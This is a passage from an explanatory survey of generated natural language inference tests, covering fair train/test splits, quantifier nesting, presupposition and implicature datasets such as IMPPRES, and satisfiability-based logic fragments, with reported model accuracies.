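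The program treats all the content words as unrelated, so the task only requires recognizing whether two words are the same and working out how quantifiers, negation and modifiers interact. It requires no facts about bakers or bread. The theorem prover Prover9 determines each label, on the assumption that every expression applies to something. This assumption avoids the problem that inferring "some" from "all" caused in the monotonicity fragments.

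In the 2018 experiments, five networks were trained on 500,000 sentence pairs and tested on 10,000 others. Three scored about 96 percent, although they had largely learned to ignore the identity of the content words. They predicted that "Every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" entails "Every wild baker sells some rock", as if the only change were the missing adverb. On pairs that are neutral only because the content words differ, the three scored between 27 and 36 percent. Such pairs can make up no more than about 6 percent of the test, so these errors barely lowered the overall score.

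### When the training data determine the answer

A random split like this one also repeats so much of the training material that a model can do well largely by memorizing. To make a harder test that is still possible, *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) starts from a deliberately simple learner. The learner is given the problem's tree structure, in which each branching point combines the values below it into a new value. At each branching point, it keeps a table of the combinations it has seen and their results, and it has no way to fill in a missing entry.

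A training set is fair if it leaves this learner with no gaps. Formally, for every branching point a and every combination i of values that can arrive there, at least one training example must bring i to a.

They illustrate the idea with eight short sentences about truth values, where T stands for something true and F for something false. An "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

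| Sentence | Value of the second part | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| If T, then T | T | T |
| If T, then not F | T | T |
| If T, then F | F | F |
| If T, then not T | F | F |
| If F, then T | T | T |
| If F, then not F | T | T |
| If F, then F | F | T |
| If F, then not T | F | T |

Suppose a model is trained on the six true sentences and tested on the two false ones. This split is unfair because the training data contain no example of "if" with a true first part and a false second part, so a model that always answers "true" fits the training data perfectly.

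Moving "If T, then F" into the training set makes the split fair. The remaining test sentence, "If T, then not T", is still new, but the simple learner can solve it. It has learned from "If F, then not T" that "not T" is false, and from "If T, then F" what "if" does with T followed by F.

A training set can be small and still be fair. Geiger and colleagues give a fair one with only four sentences: "If T, then F", "If T, then not F", "If F, then T" and "If F, then not T".

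The example also shows why a fair training set must label the parts of a sentence. In training, "not T" occurs only after "If F", which makes the whole sentence true whatever follows. A learner who saw only the labels of whole sentences could not learn that "not T" is false.

In the inference data, the values are relations between matching phrases in the premise and the hypothesis. There are seven, including equality, being more specific, being more general, and exclusion. For example, "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "No tall kid does not kick some large rock", and the tree reaches this answer in four steps:

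1. "Happily kicks" is more specific than "kicks", and "rock" is more general than "large rock".
2. "Happily kicks every rock" is therefore more specific than "kicks some large rock".
3. It follows that "happily kicks every rock" excludes "does not kick some large rock".
4. If every tall kid does the former, no tall kid does the latter, so the premise entails the hypothesis.

The last step combines the pair "every" and "no" with the exclusion relation. A fair training set must include this pair, and every other pair, with each relation it can combine with. Some earlier tests did not meet this requirement. In 2013, for example, Samuel Bowman held out every example of a chosen pair of quantifiers, so models had to guess how the pair behaves.

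### Failures on a fair test

The hardest fair split includes only the combinations that the simple learner needs. Geiger and colleagues checked that this learner solves it perfectly, and they trained the networks on the relations between phrases as well as between whole sentences. The table compares the results with those from the random split.

| Model | How it works | Random split | Hardest fair split |
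|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | averages the words of each sentence | 69.7% | 54.0% |
| LSTM | reads each sentence in order | 95.6% | 52.5% |
| LSTM with attention | can also match words across sentences | 95.8% | 47.3% |
| TreeNN | follows each sentence's own tree | 96.0% | 53.7% |
| CompTreeNN | compares both sentences along one shared tree | 99.9% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | the same, with a richer way of combining values | not tested | 90.3% |

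The four standard networks did better than the 33 percent expected from guessing, but worse than a program that only counted negative expressions ("no", "not every" and "does not") would do. Geiger and colleagues point out that, counted over both sentences, an entailment in this fragment always contains an even number of these expressions and a contradiction always contains an odd number. A program that used this count and never answered "neutral" would score 67 percent.

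Geiger and colleagues blamed the poor results on the design of the networks. CBoW, the plain LSTM and TreeNN each compress a whole sentence into 100 numbers before comparing it with the other sentence, and doubling the size to 200 made almost no difference. Only the models with a built-in shared tree did well.

Two years later, results with BERT weakened this diagnosis. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on the hardest fair split, again with labels for the phrases. It scored 88.5 percent without a built-in tree, while a new LSTM scored 46.3 percent. The researchers swapped parts of the networks' internal states between items and found that BERT partly reproduces the steps of the tree and the LSTM does not.

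Researchers still disagree about whether a test has to be fair in this sense. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, point out that the 2019 paper introduces its condition as sufficient for fairness and then calls it a minimal requirement. They accept that it is sufficient but think it is too strict to be necessary, because people readily understand structures they have never seen. Their example begins "The fact that the hedgehog ate almost the whole cake" and continues for another 22 words before its main verb.

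The argument is a good reason to use unfair tests, but it does not make failures on them easier to interpret. A person would pass the unfair version of the "if" test because they already know what "if" means. A network trained from scratch lacks that knowledge, so its failure shows only that it generalized differently from its training data than a person would.

### New pairings and deeper sentences

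*Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2020) tests whether models can combine things they have seen separately. Its premises come from a context-free grammar, whose rules can place one clause inside another to any depth. The grammar has four upward quantifiers ("some", "a few", "at least three", "more than three") and four downward ones ("no", "few", "at most three", "less than three").

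The program makes the hypothesis with one of seven kinds of replacement, such as changing "dogs" to "animals" or adding an adjective. The two labels, entailment and non-entailment, are equally common, so guessing would score 50 percent. The results from the theorem prover Vampire matched every label.

The smallest training set combines one quantifier with all seven replacements, and one replacement with all eight quantifiers. For example, it may include adjectives added and removed after "some", and "dogs" exchanged for "animals" after "no". The test then asks whether "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran". A learner that assumes each quantifier always works in the same direction can work out the answer from the training data.

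BERT was right on about 75 percent of the new pairings, while an LSTM and its tree-based version, TreeLSTM, stayed near chance. When the training data also included one upward and one downward quantifier with all the replacements, BERT scored 100 percent. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) still found BERT's performance limited when it was trained on 3,270 of these pairs and tested on about 9,112 others.

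All three models did much worse when the test sentences began with "Slowly" or "Near the shore", although neither opening affects the inference. The training data contained no sentences with such openings, so the simple learner would fail on them too. Moisio and colleagues would presumably think it reasonable to expect a model to handle these sentences, since any reader of English can.

To test nesting, Yanaka and colleagues trained models on shallow sentences and tested them on deeper ones. A sentence of depth 1 has no embedded clause, and each further level adds one. They averaged accuracy over five runs.

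| Model | Depths in training | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 and 2 | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| LSTM | 1 and 2 | 75% | 58% | 46% |
| TreeLSTM | 1 and 2 | 86% | 59% | 48% |
| BERT | 1 to 3 | 100% | 78% | 54% |
| LSTM | 1 to 3 | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| TreeLSTM | 1 to 3 | 98% | 68% | 50% |

The models could partly handle one extra level of nesting, but at two extra levels they scored close to chance. Even at one extra level, BERT's scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points across runs.

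Sentences also get longer as depth increases, from an average of 4.6 words at depth 1 to 16.6 at depth 4, and many of the deeper ones are barely readable. One premise of depth 3 is "Some elephant no rabbit which touched a few dogs hit rushed."

A test in the opposite direction avoids this problem. After training only on depth 3, BERT scored 100 percent at that depth and 50 percent at depths 1 and 2, where the sentences are shorter and easier. It had evidently learned something that works only for sentences of one shape. Its score on the short sentences hardly varied between runs, as would happen if it gave nearly all of them the same answer. But the training data had labels only for whole pairs, so it did not fully meet the fairness condition.

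### Negation and the role of pretraining

Fine-tuning examples are only part of the evidence a pretrained model learns from. The negation experiments in the previous section show how much this matters. In those experiments, Geiger and colleagues replaced nouns in SNLI sentences to make a dataset called MoNLI.

BERT scored 2.2 percent on negated sentences before fine-tuning, but the test was not fair because the model's training data, SNLI, has only 38 examples with a negation in both premise and hypothesis. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, left the results almost unchanged, but Geiger and colleagues suspect that few of those examples require the reasoning being tested.

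The fine-tuning split was meant to be "hard, but fair". BERT was trained on negated sentences about trees, boats and instruments, then tested on negated sentences about dogs, buildings and balls. Its answers to sentences without "not" had already shown that it could relate the test nouns correctly, and the training data included examples of "not" reversing the answer for other nouns. Only the combination was new, so BERT's 90.0 percent accuracy after fine-tuning suggests that it could apply the effect of "not" to the test nouns.

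BERT's knowledge of the nouns came mainly from pretraining. It still scored 96.7 percent when trained only on the negated sentences, without SNLI. Without pretraining as well, its score fell to 62.3 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A split that is fair to a pretrained model can therefore be unfair to one trained from scratch.

Geiger and colleagues also checked whether BERT stores which of the two nouns is more general. Small classifiers could read this from 34 of the 36 places tested in the network. The swaps of internal states described in the previous section are stronger evidence, because a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

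### Prompted models

People outside the developer don't know exactly what text a current commercial model was trained on, so they cannot check whether a test is fair to it. They can at least test each quantifier separately before testing the combination. If a model interprets "no" and "at least two" correctly on their own but fails when one is nested inside the other, the problem is probably in combining them.

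Sun and Venant take this approach in *Q-COMP*, a 2026 study from the French language technology conference TALN. A context-free grammar generates French descriptions such as "triangle connected to all the diamonds connected to at least one circle". The program also creates six objects, gives each a shape and connects them at random. It then works out which objects fit the description, starting from the innermost phrase. In one example, the only circle is object 2, the only diamond connected to it is object 4, and the only triangle connected to that diamond is object 6, which is the answer.

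The dataset has 14,160 items with one to four nested quantifiers. The quantifiers are *tous* ("all"), *aucun* ("no"), *plusieurs* ("several", which the program treats as "at least two"), "at least one" and "at least two". Models have to find all the objects that fit, find one of them, or say whether a given object fits. The table shows average accuracy in the nesting experiment when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the "hard" version, a model cannot get the right answer by listing every object of the first shape named.

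| Model | Standard version | "Hard" version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (given pictures) | 37% | 34% |

When GPT-4o had to find all the objects, it scored 98 percent with one quantifier, 71 percent with two and 30 percent with four. Sun and Venant conclude that the model has learned what the quantifiers mean but does not combine them as the formal rules do.

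Their error analysis suggests a narrower problem, at least with two quantifiers. Of the 41 errors they examined, 36 involved *aucun* followed by a description that fits nothing. In one item, the model had to find the diamonds connected to no square of a certain kind. There were no squares at all, so every diamond qualified. GPT-4o correctly reasoned that no diamond could be connected to a square, but then answered that no diamond fit the description.

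Such cases made up 58 of the 120 items at this depth. If the count covers a single run, GPT-4o made five errors on the other 62. Sun and Venant required three quarters of the answers to contain at least one object, which may have favoured such cases, because when the description after *aucun* matches nothing, every object of the right shape counts as an answer. They give no similar breakdown for three or four quantifiers, where accuracy was much lower.

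The smaller models also had trouble with single quantifiers. Qwen2.5-14B found all the right objects for only 66 percent of the descriptions with *tous*, about 30 points below its score on the others. In 44 percent of these errors, it took "all the triangles" to require at least two triangles. The plural suggests more than one, so some French speakers might read it the same way. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only model in the study trained specifically for reasoning, scored 59 percent on *tous*, 58 percent on *aucun* and 52 percent on *plusieurs*. It often returned the objects at the wrong end of the connection.

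Sun and Venant also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on examples with one and two quantifiers. On examples with three, its accuracy at finding all the objects rose from 25 to 78 percent in the standard version, but only from 28 to 41 percent in the "hard" one. The gap suggests that training on the standard version mostly taught the model to list every object of the first shape named. Sun and Venant warn that such biases may explain part of the improvement.

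GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the only reasoning model tested was small, so these scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. Testing those models requires harder items and better control over what makes the items hard. *QMFOL* (2026) presents a generator that varies depth, width and the number of irrelevant statements separately, and uses it to build a set of 2,880 problems. The problems range in depth from 5 to 20, with equal numbers for each combination of depth and width. But the logic is monadic, meaning each predicate describes one thing at a time, so it cannot express the relation in "Every baker eats some bread".

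Deeper nesting also makes it harder to keep the wording faithful to the formula. *FOL2NS* (Jia, 2026) generates formulas with nested quantifiers and turns them into English with a combination of rules and fine-tuned language models. The sentences are fluent, but they express the intended meaning less precisely as the formulas become more complex. A label computed from the formula may then be wrong for the sentence the model reads.

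Even a short sentence can have a reading that its label doesn't account for. In *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, Fang, Li and Cong (2025) paired English and Chinese sentences with short stories that fit one reading or the other. They then measured the probability that seven older models, none larger than 7 billion parameters, assigned to each sentence after each story. For "Every child climbed a tree", six models assigned a clearly higher probability after the story in which each child climbs a different tree, which is also the reading people prefer. For "A child climbed every tree", four assigned a clearly higher probability after the story in which different children climb the trees, whereas people prefer the reading in which a single child climbs them all. The measure is indirect, because a story's wording can also make a sentence more probable. But a model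 that favors the reading with different children could reason correctly and still be marked wrong on a test that, like the Stanford fragment, always takes the quantifiers in the order they appear.

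## IMPPRES: generated tests of presupposition and implicature

In the fragments described so far, the truth conditions of the sentences were meant to determine every label. People also draw inferences that truth conditions alone don't support. Someone who says "Jo stopped smoking" claims that Jo doesn't smoke now and takes for granted that Jo used to. With "Jo didn't stop smoking", the speaker claims that Jo still smokes, and still takes for granted that Jo used to. Linguists call this background information a presupposition, and the word or construction that introduces it (here "stop") a trigger. Negating a sentence or turning it into a question normally cancels its entailments, but its presuppositions usually survive, or "project".

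A scalar implicature is a different kind of inference. From "Jo ate some of the cake", listeners usually conclude that Jo didn't eat all of it. The sentence would still be true if Jo had eaten the whole cake, but a speaker who knew that would normally have said "all". A speaker can take an implicature back without contradiction: "Jo ate some of the cake. In fact, Jo ate all of it."

It is unclear how to label an item with the premise "Jo ate some of the cake" and the hypothesis "Jo didn't eat all of the cake". It is neutral by logic, but an entailment by the standard of the first RTE competition, which asked what a reader would typically infer. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, regard both answers as reasonable. Their dataset, IMPPRES, gives every such item a logical label and a pragmatic label based on what a speaker would normally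 mean.

IMPPRES gives presuppositions a single label. Linguists disagree about whether presuppositions belong to a sentence's meaning, but listeners do learn from them. Someone who didn't know that Sweden had a king learns this on hearing that the King of Sweden wears glasses. Jeretič and colleagues therefore count a presupposition as entailed.

### Words with grammatical features

IMPPRES draws on a lexicon of more than 3,000 words and phrases. Most of them combine less freely than those in HANS, so the lexicon records each entry's grammatical and semantic features. When a template needs a verb phrase, the program picks a verb and looks up what it requires. For example, "yawn" needs no object, while "learn" can take a clause, as in "Sue learned why Candice testified". The program then fills the remaining slots with words whose features fit.

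A set of related items built from the same words is a paradigm. For presuppositions, each paradigm has 19 pairs. The table gives all 19 for one trigger, the possessive in "Jo's cat":

| Premise | Jo has a cat. | Jo doesn't have a cat. | Amy has a cat. | Jo's cat yawned. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo's cat yawned. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | not used |
| Jo's cat didn't yawn. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | contradiction |
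| It's possible that Jo's cat yawned. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | neutral |
| Did Jo's cat yawn? | entailment | contradiction | neutral | neutral |
| If Jo's cat yawned, it's OK. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | neutral |

The last column contains four control items to detect models that ignore "didn't" or "if", since such models would still get the other columns right.

"Entailment" has a looser meaning here than in the earlier fragments, because the labels describe what a listener would normally infer. A question is neither true nor false, so nothing can follow from its truth. A speaker can also reject a presupposition, as in "Jo's cat didn't yawn, because Jo doesn't have a cat".

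For implicatures, each paradigm has 12 pairs. Six are controls that are contradictions on either reading, such as "all" with "none". The other six have two labels each, shown here for sentences like "Some skateboards tipped over":

| Premise | Hypothesis | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | neutral | entailment |
| not all | some | neutral | entailment |
| some | all | neutral | contradiction |
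| all | some | entailment | contradiction |
| not all | none | neutral | contradiction |
| none | not all | entailment | contradiction |

IMPPRES covers eight presupposition triggers and six types of scale, with 100 paradigms for each. Jeretič and colleagues report a total of 25,500 pairs, which is 3,100 more than these numbers give. The difference is exactly the size of one more presupposition dataset plus one more scale dataset. The extra scale dataset is probably a second set of numerals, since the paper lists two numeral scales.

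### What BERT inferred after training on MultiNLI

Jeretič and colleagues tested BERT and two simpler models, all trained on MultiNLI. They didn't train any model on IMPPRES, because generated sentences contain regularities that a model could exploit.

BERT got the implicature controls right for every scale. On the six "some" and "all" items with two labels, it gave the pragmatic answer 55 percent of the time, the logical answer 36 percent and neither 9 percent. It was more often pragmatic when the word that triggers the implicature was in the premise, and less often when the sentences contained a negation. The paper's abstract describes BERT as reliably treating the implicatures of "some" as entailments, which overstates the result because BERT gave the logical answer about a third of the time.

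The other scales provided little evidence about implicature because BERT didn't distinguish the words' meanings well enough. It treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms, and "or" and "and" too, so it predicted entailment in both directions.

Results for presuppositions varied by trigger. The last column of the next table shows how often BERT accepted the presupposition when the premise was a plain statement.

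| Trigger | Premise | Presupposition | Accepted by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessive | Bill's handyman won. | Bill has a handyman. | always |
| "It is … who" | It is Sandra who disliked Veronica. | Someone disliked Veronica. | always |
| "Only" | Only Lucille went to Spain. | Lucille went to Spain. | always |
| Embedded question | Sue learned why Candice testified. | Candice testified. | usually |
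| Change of state | The cat escaped. | The cat used to be captive. | not reliably |
| "It is … who" (uniqueness) | It is Sandra who disliked Veronica. | Exactly one person disliked Veronica. | almost never |
| "Both" | Both flowers that bloomed died. | Exactly two flowers bloomed. | almost never |
| "All" with a number | All six roses that bloomed died. | Exactly six roses bloomed. | almost never |

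Some of these results may have little to do with presupposition. "Lucille went to Spain" and "Candice testified" appear word for word in their premises, and the HANS experiments showed that BERT tends to accept such hypotheses. The three presuppositions it almost never accepted all contain "exactly". Jeretič and colleagues suspect that the workers who wrote MultiNLI often used this word in neutral hypotheses.

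The projection test covered only the paradigms in which BERT had answered both the relevant control and the plain statement correctly. In these, BERT labelled the presupposition as entailed at least 80 percent of the time when the premise was a negation, a question, a conditional or a statement of possibility. It labelled the denial of the presupposition a contradiction more than 90 percent of the time. But neither BERT nor the simpler models reliably beat chance when the hypothesis was about someone else, as with the premise "Did Jo's cat yawn?" and the hypothesis "Amy has a cat". A model that ignored whose cat it was could produce the same pattern.

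Three experts in semantics read 200 pairs from MultiNLI to check whether BERT could have learned these inferences there. At least two of them agreed on a presupposition in eight pairs and on an implicature in three. Only one pair matched a type in IMPPRES. Jeretič and colleagues conclude that training on inference data encourages models to learn some pragmatic inferences but not others, and that BERT probably drew on knowledge from pretraining. Still, one matching pair in 200 would mean about 2,000 in the whole corpus, though this estimate is very rough because it rests on a single example.

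### Checking generated sentences with human raters

Even with detailed features, the program produces odd sentences such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta". Jeretič and colleagues mention this problem but report no human ratings of their items. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) used an earlier version of the same program and collected human ratings.

BLiMP tests grammar with minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences of which only one is acceptable, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A language model passes an item if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so it needs no training on labelled examples. There are 67 paradigms with 1,000 pairs each. (In BLiMP, a paradigm is a type of contrast, not a set of items built from the same words.)

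Twenty people each judged five pairs from every paradigm. The majority chose the sentence marked as acceptable in 96.4 percent of the pairs, while individual raters did so 88.6 percent of the time. Warstadt and colleagues kept a paradigm only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, and two paradigms failed. This check can detect a broken template, but a paradigm with faults scattered across a fifth of its pairs would still pass about three times in four.

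BLiMP contains odd sentences too, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that these do little harm because both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the oddness cancels out when they are compared. An inference item has no matched sentence to compare against, so a strange premise may affect the answer. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for often producing implausible sentences with little variety in structure.

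Most of BLiMP's successors also generate their sentences automatically. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) compares seven of them, and only one, a Japanese set of 331 pairs, was not generated this way. The largest, MultiBLiMP, has 125,000 pairs in 106 languages. Beauchemin and colleagues instead built 1,761 Quebec French pairs by hand from examples on a government language-advice site, and twelve native speakers judged every pair.

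On average, 86 percent of the speakers' votes agreed with the majority. Agreement was 96 percent for verb endings in "-é" and "-er", but only 70 percent for sentences that end in a stranded preposition. Twelve people voting at random would average 61 percent, because some majority nearly always forms by chance. So writing the sentences by hand doesn't guarantee that speakers will agree about them.

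A recent Japanese inference set went through a stricter check than BLiMP. In *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, Mikami and Yanaka (2026) started from problems written by experts and had GPT-5.1 create variants by replacing the nouns, verbs and other content words. Three native speakers without linguistic training labelled two variants of each problem and could also mark them as unnatural. The researchers kept all of a problem's variants if the majority agreed with the intended label on both, inspected them all if it agreed on only one, and discarded them all if it agreed on neither. This removed about a quarter of the items.

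### "She realized" and "I hope"

Presupposition triggers can also test whether a model's answers account for the words around a statement. "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" uses a factive verb, which presupposes that a balloon did hit one, while "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" uses a non-factive verb, which, like "hope", leaves this open. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) put each premise from a set of simple inference items into both kinds of context. They used 23 presupposition triggers, which leave the correct label unchanged, and 23 non-factive expressions, which make it neutral.

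The table shows the accuracy of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. People scored between 89 and 100 percent in every cell.

| Inference | Plain premise | Under a presupposition trigger | Under a non-factive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A balloon hit a post", so something did | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| "She planted blue and purple pansies", so she planted pansies | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| "Susan made a dress", but not necessarily a long one | 56% | 53% | 69% |
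| "They were allegedly living there", but perhaps they weren't | 38% | 30% | not tested |

In the first row, GPT-4 went from perfect to almost always wrong. Given "I hope Crown Princess Mary has given birth", it would typically conclude that someone had given birth. GPT-3.5 and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT chose "entailment" more often in both contexts, whether or not that was correct. When asked to reason step by step, that version of ChatGPT chose "entailment" less often in both contexts, so it still failed to distinguish them.

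These models accepted the hypothesis more often when the premise was embedded. The overlap shortcut from HANS doesn't explain this, because an embedded premise shares a smaller proportion of its words with the hypothesis than a plain one does. A loose notion of entailment doesn't explain it either, because human raters almost unanimously chose neutral for the non-factive items.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) reports a related weakness in ten newer models. The user makes a statement such as "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes even if X is false, but with some verbs the models confirmed the belief less often when the claim was false. Accuracy was up to 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones with one verb, and 14 points lower with another. The task tests whether a model can keep a person's belief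 separate from the facts, not whether it infers X from the belief, so it can't show whether the error that Basmov and colleagues found has disappeared.

### Presupposition in newer models

Mikami and Yanaka's Japanese set tests particles such as *mo* ("also"). For example, "Taro might have come too" presupposes that someone other than Taro came. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 85.1 percent on the whole set but only 41.5 percent on the 1,057 items that require presupposition, so it got about 95 percent of the others right. Two much smaller models scored higher on the presupposition items, at 59.5 and 53.6 percent, but the one that scored 53.6 percent answered "yes" to most problems in the set regardless of content.

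Mikami and Yanaka attribute the low scores to a poor understanding of presupposition. They read the reasoning of one 8-billion-parameter model, which often missed the presupposed information or treated "might" as cancelling it. GPT-5.2 may have made the same mistakes, or it may have applied a strict standard under which "Taro might have come too" doesn't prove that anyone came. Its labels alone don't show which explanation is right.

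Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the overall accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model from 70.3 to 97.6 percent. However, the example differed from the test item only in its content words and had the same label, so the model could have just copied that label.

Conditionals are harder, because speakers may not draw the inference that a theory predicts. In IMPPRES, the trigger is always in the "if" clause. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts it in the main clause. Someone who says "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" takes the sister's existence for granted. "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" may suggest only that, if he dives, he has a wetsuit.

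In one study, 120 people and four models rated, from 0 to 7, how likely the presupposed fact was. People gave lower ratings when the "if" clause had nothing to do with the fact. The theory predicts higher ratings in such cases, because people should then take the fact to hold unconditionally. GPT-5 did give higher ratings, averaging 6.5 for unrelated clauses and 5.8 for closely related ones when the items had no added context, but its ratings didn't correlate significantly with people's. If a generator took its labels from the theory, GPT-5 would get credit for differing from human readers.

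Recognising a presupposition doesn't mean one should accept it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measures factual accuracy on questions that presuppose a claim with varying strength. From the weakest presuppositions to the strongest, accuracy fell from 70.6 to 54.5 percent for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B at medium effort. Qwen 3 8B fell from 68.0 to 61.6 percent when it answered immediately, but only from 68.2 to 67.3 percent when it reasoned first.

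### Implicature and time to think

The way researchers test for implicatures can affect the results as much as which model they test. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested two older model families on 60 scales. After "The movie is good", small Qwen2 models seldom gave "The movie is not excellent" a higher probability than "The movie is excellent". When the prompt asked them to choose one of the two as a conclusion, the rate at which they picked "not excellent" was often close to 100%.

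In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning at length before answering changes how models interpret IMPPRES items. They told the model that a speaker had said "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys play. In 30 of 40 open models, switching reasoning on significantly reduced the rate of pragmatic readings for "some", "or" or both. In GPT-5, high reasoning effort lowered the rate by about 20 percentage points for each word compared with minimal effort.

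To see when the interpretation changes, the researchers cut off a model's reasoning at different points and made it answer immediately. Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer for "some" in 35.8 percent of cases with no reasoning, 52.0 percent after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 1.1 percent after it finished reasoning. Its reasoning seems to reach the speaker's probable meaning and then drop it because it doesn't strictly follow. Reasoning did, however, raise the model's accuracy on presuppositions by 22 points.

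Not every model followed this pattern. Reasoning made DeepSeek-V4 more pragmatic about "some". It also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more pragmatic when the model was asked what the speaker believed, but slightly less so when it was asked whether "not all" follows from the sentence. The second question is closer to an ordinary inference task, which encourages the logical answer. A test that accepted only the pragmatic label would mark the logical answer wrong, although IMPPRES treats both answers as rational.

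Generated items also leave out most of the context that people use to work out what a speaker means. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 implicatures, some from recorded telephone conversations and newspaper articles. The strongest models they tested, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people on implicatures from "some" and on implied causes in news stories. Models struggled to beat chance on implicatures from real conversations. In one of these conversations, a speaker mentions living close to a golf course, which implies that the family plays golf near home. Models also often accepted the implied statement even when the researchers removed the context or the remark that implied it, much as earlier models had guessed SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone.

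## Sets of sentences labelled by a theorem prover

Some researchers test only what follows logically, leaving out what speakers imply, and make the logic harder. They give a model a list of sentences, often fifteen or more, and ask whether the set is satisfiable, meaning that all the sentences could be true together. A theorem prover supplies the gold labels, so people don't have to label the items themselves.

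### How satisfiability covers entailment

Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, give this example:

- All scholars love all artists.
- Some artists are musicians.
- Some scholars love no musician.

If some artists are musicians, then at least one person, say Mia, is both. If some scholars love no musician, then there is a scholar, say Sam, who doesn't love Mia. But if all scholars love all artists, Sam does love Mia. No situation makes all three sentences true, so the set is unsatisfiable.

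The same reasoning proves an entailment. If all scholars love all artists and some artists are musicians, then every scholar loves some musician, because the opposite led to a contradiction. A program can test any entailment this way by adding the negation of the hypothesis to the premises. If the resulting set is unsatisfiable, the premises entail the hypothesis. To test for contradiction, the program adds the hypothesis itself and checks whether that set is unsatisfiable. If both sets are satisfiable, the label is neutral.

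Two satisfiability checks are therefore enough to tell the three NLI labels apart, provided the fragment can express the negation of each of its sentences. So Schlegel and colleagues drop the labels and ask models only whether a set of sentences is satisfiable.

One can show that a set of sentences is satisfiable by describing a situation in which they are all true. For example, "All scholars love all artists", "All artists are musicians" and "Some scholars love all musicians" are all true in a village whose only inhabitant is a scholar, an artist and a musician, and loves herself.

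### From syllogisms to pronouns

The difficulty of this task depends on which sentence forms the fragment allows. In the nineteenth century, the logician Augustus De Morgan pointed out that the syllogistic cannot derive "Everything that kills a man kills an animal" from "Every man is an animal", because none of its forms has a verb with an object. Pratt-Hartmann and Moss (2008), in *Logics for the Relational Syllogistic*, added such forms to the syllogistic step by step and worked out how much computation each version requires.

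Madusanka and colleagues used these results to build a series of five fragments, ordered by complexity. The table gives an example sentence from each fragment, its formula, and the complexity class of the fragment's satisfiability problem.

| Fragment | Example of a new sentence form | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogistic, with nouns like "non-artist" | Some non-artist is not a beekeeper. | ∃x (¬artist(x) ∧ ¬beekeeper(x)) | NLOGSPACE |
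| Relative clauses | Every artist who is not a musician is a writer. | ∀x ((artist(x) ∧ ¬musician(x)) → writer(x)) | NP |
| Transitive verbs | Every carpenter admires some writer. | ∀x (carpenter(x) → ∃y (writer(y) ∧ admire(x, y))) | EXPTIME |
| Verbs inside relative clauses | Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician. | ∀x ((carpenter(x) ∧ ∃y (writer(y) ∧ admire(x, y))) → electrician(x)) | EXPTIME |
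| Pronouns | Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him. | ∃x (artist(x) ∧ ∀y ((beekeeper(y) ∧ admire(y, x)) → ¬hate(x, y))) | NEXPTIME |

A complexity class describes how the time or memory a computer needs grows, in the worst case, as the set of sentences gets longer. The next table lists the classes from easiest to hardest, including one that Schlegel and colleagues use.

| Class | Deciding whether a set is satisfiable … |
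|---|---|
| NLOGSPACE | takes very little memory, like exploring a network while remembering only one's current position |
| PTIME | takes a time that grows moderately, as a fixed power of the length |
| NP | is quick if someone proposes a situation to check, but nobody knows a quick method that always finds one |
| EXPTIME | can take a time that grows exponentially with the length |
| NEXPTIME | can take exponentially long even if someone proposes a situation, because the situation may itself be enormous |

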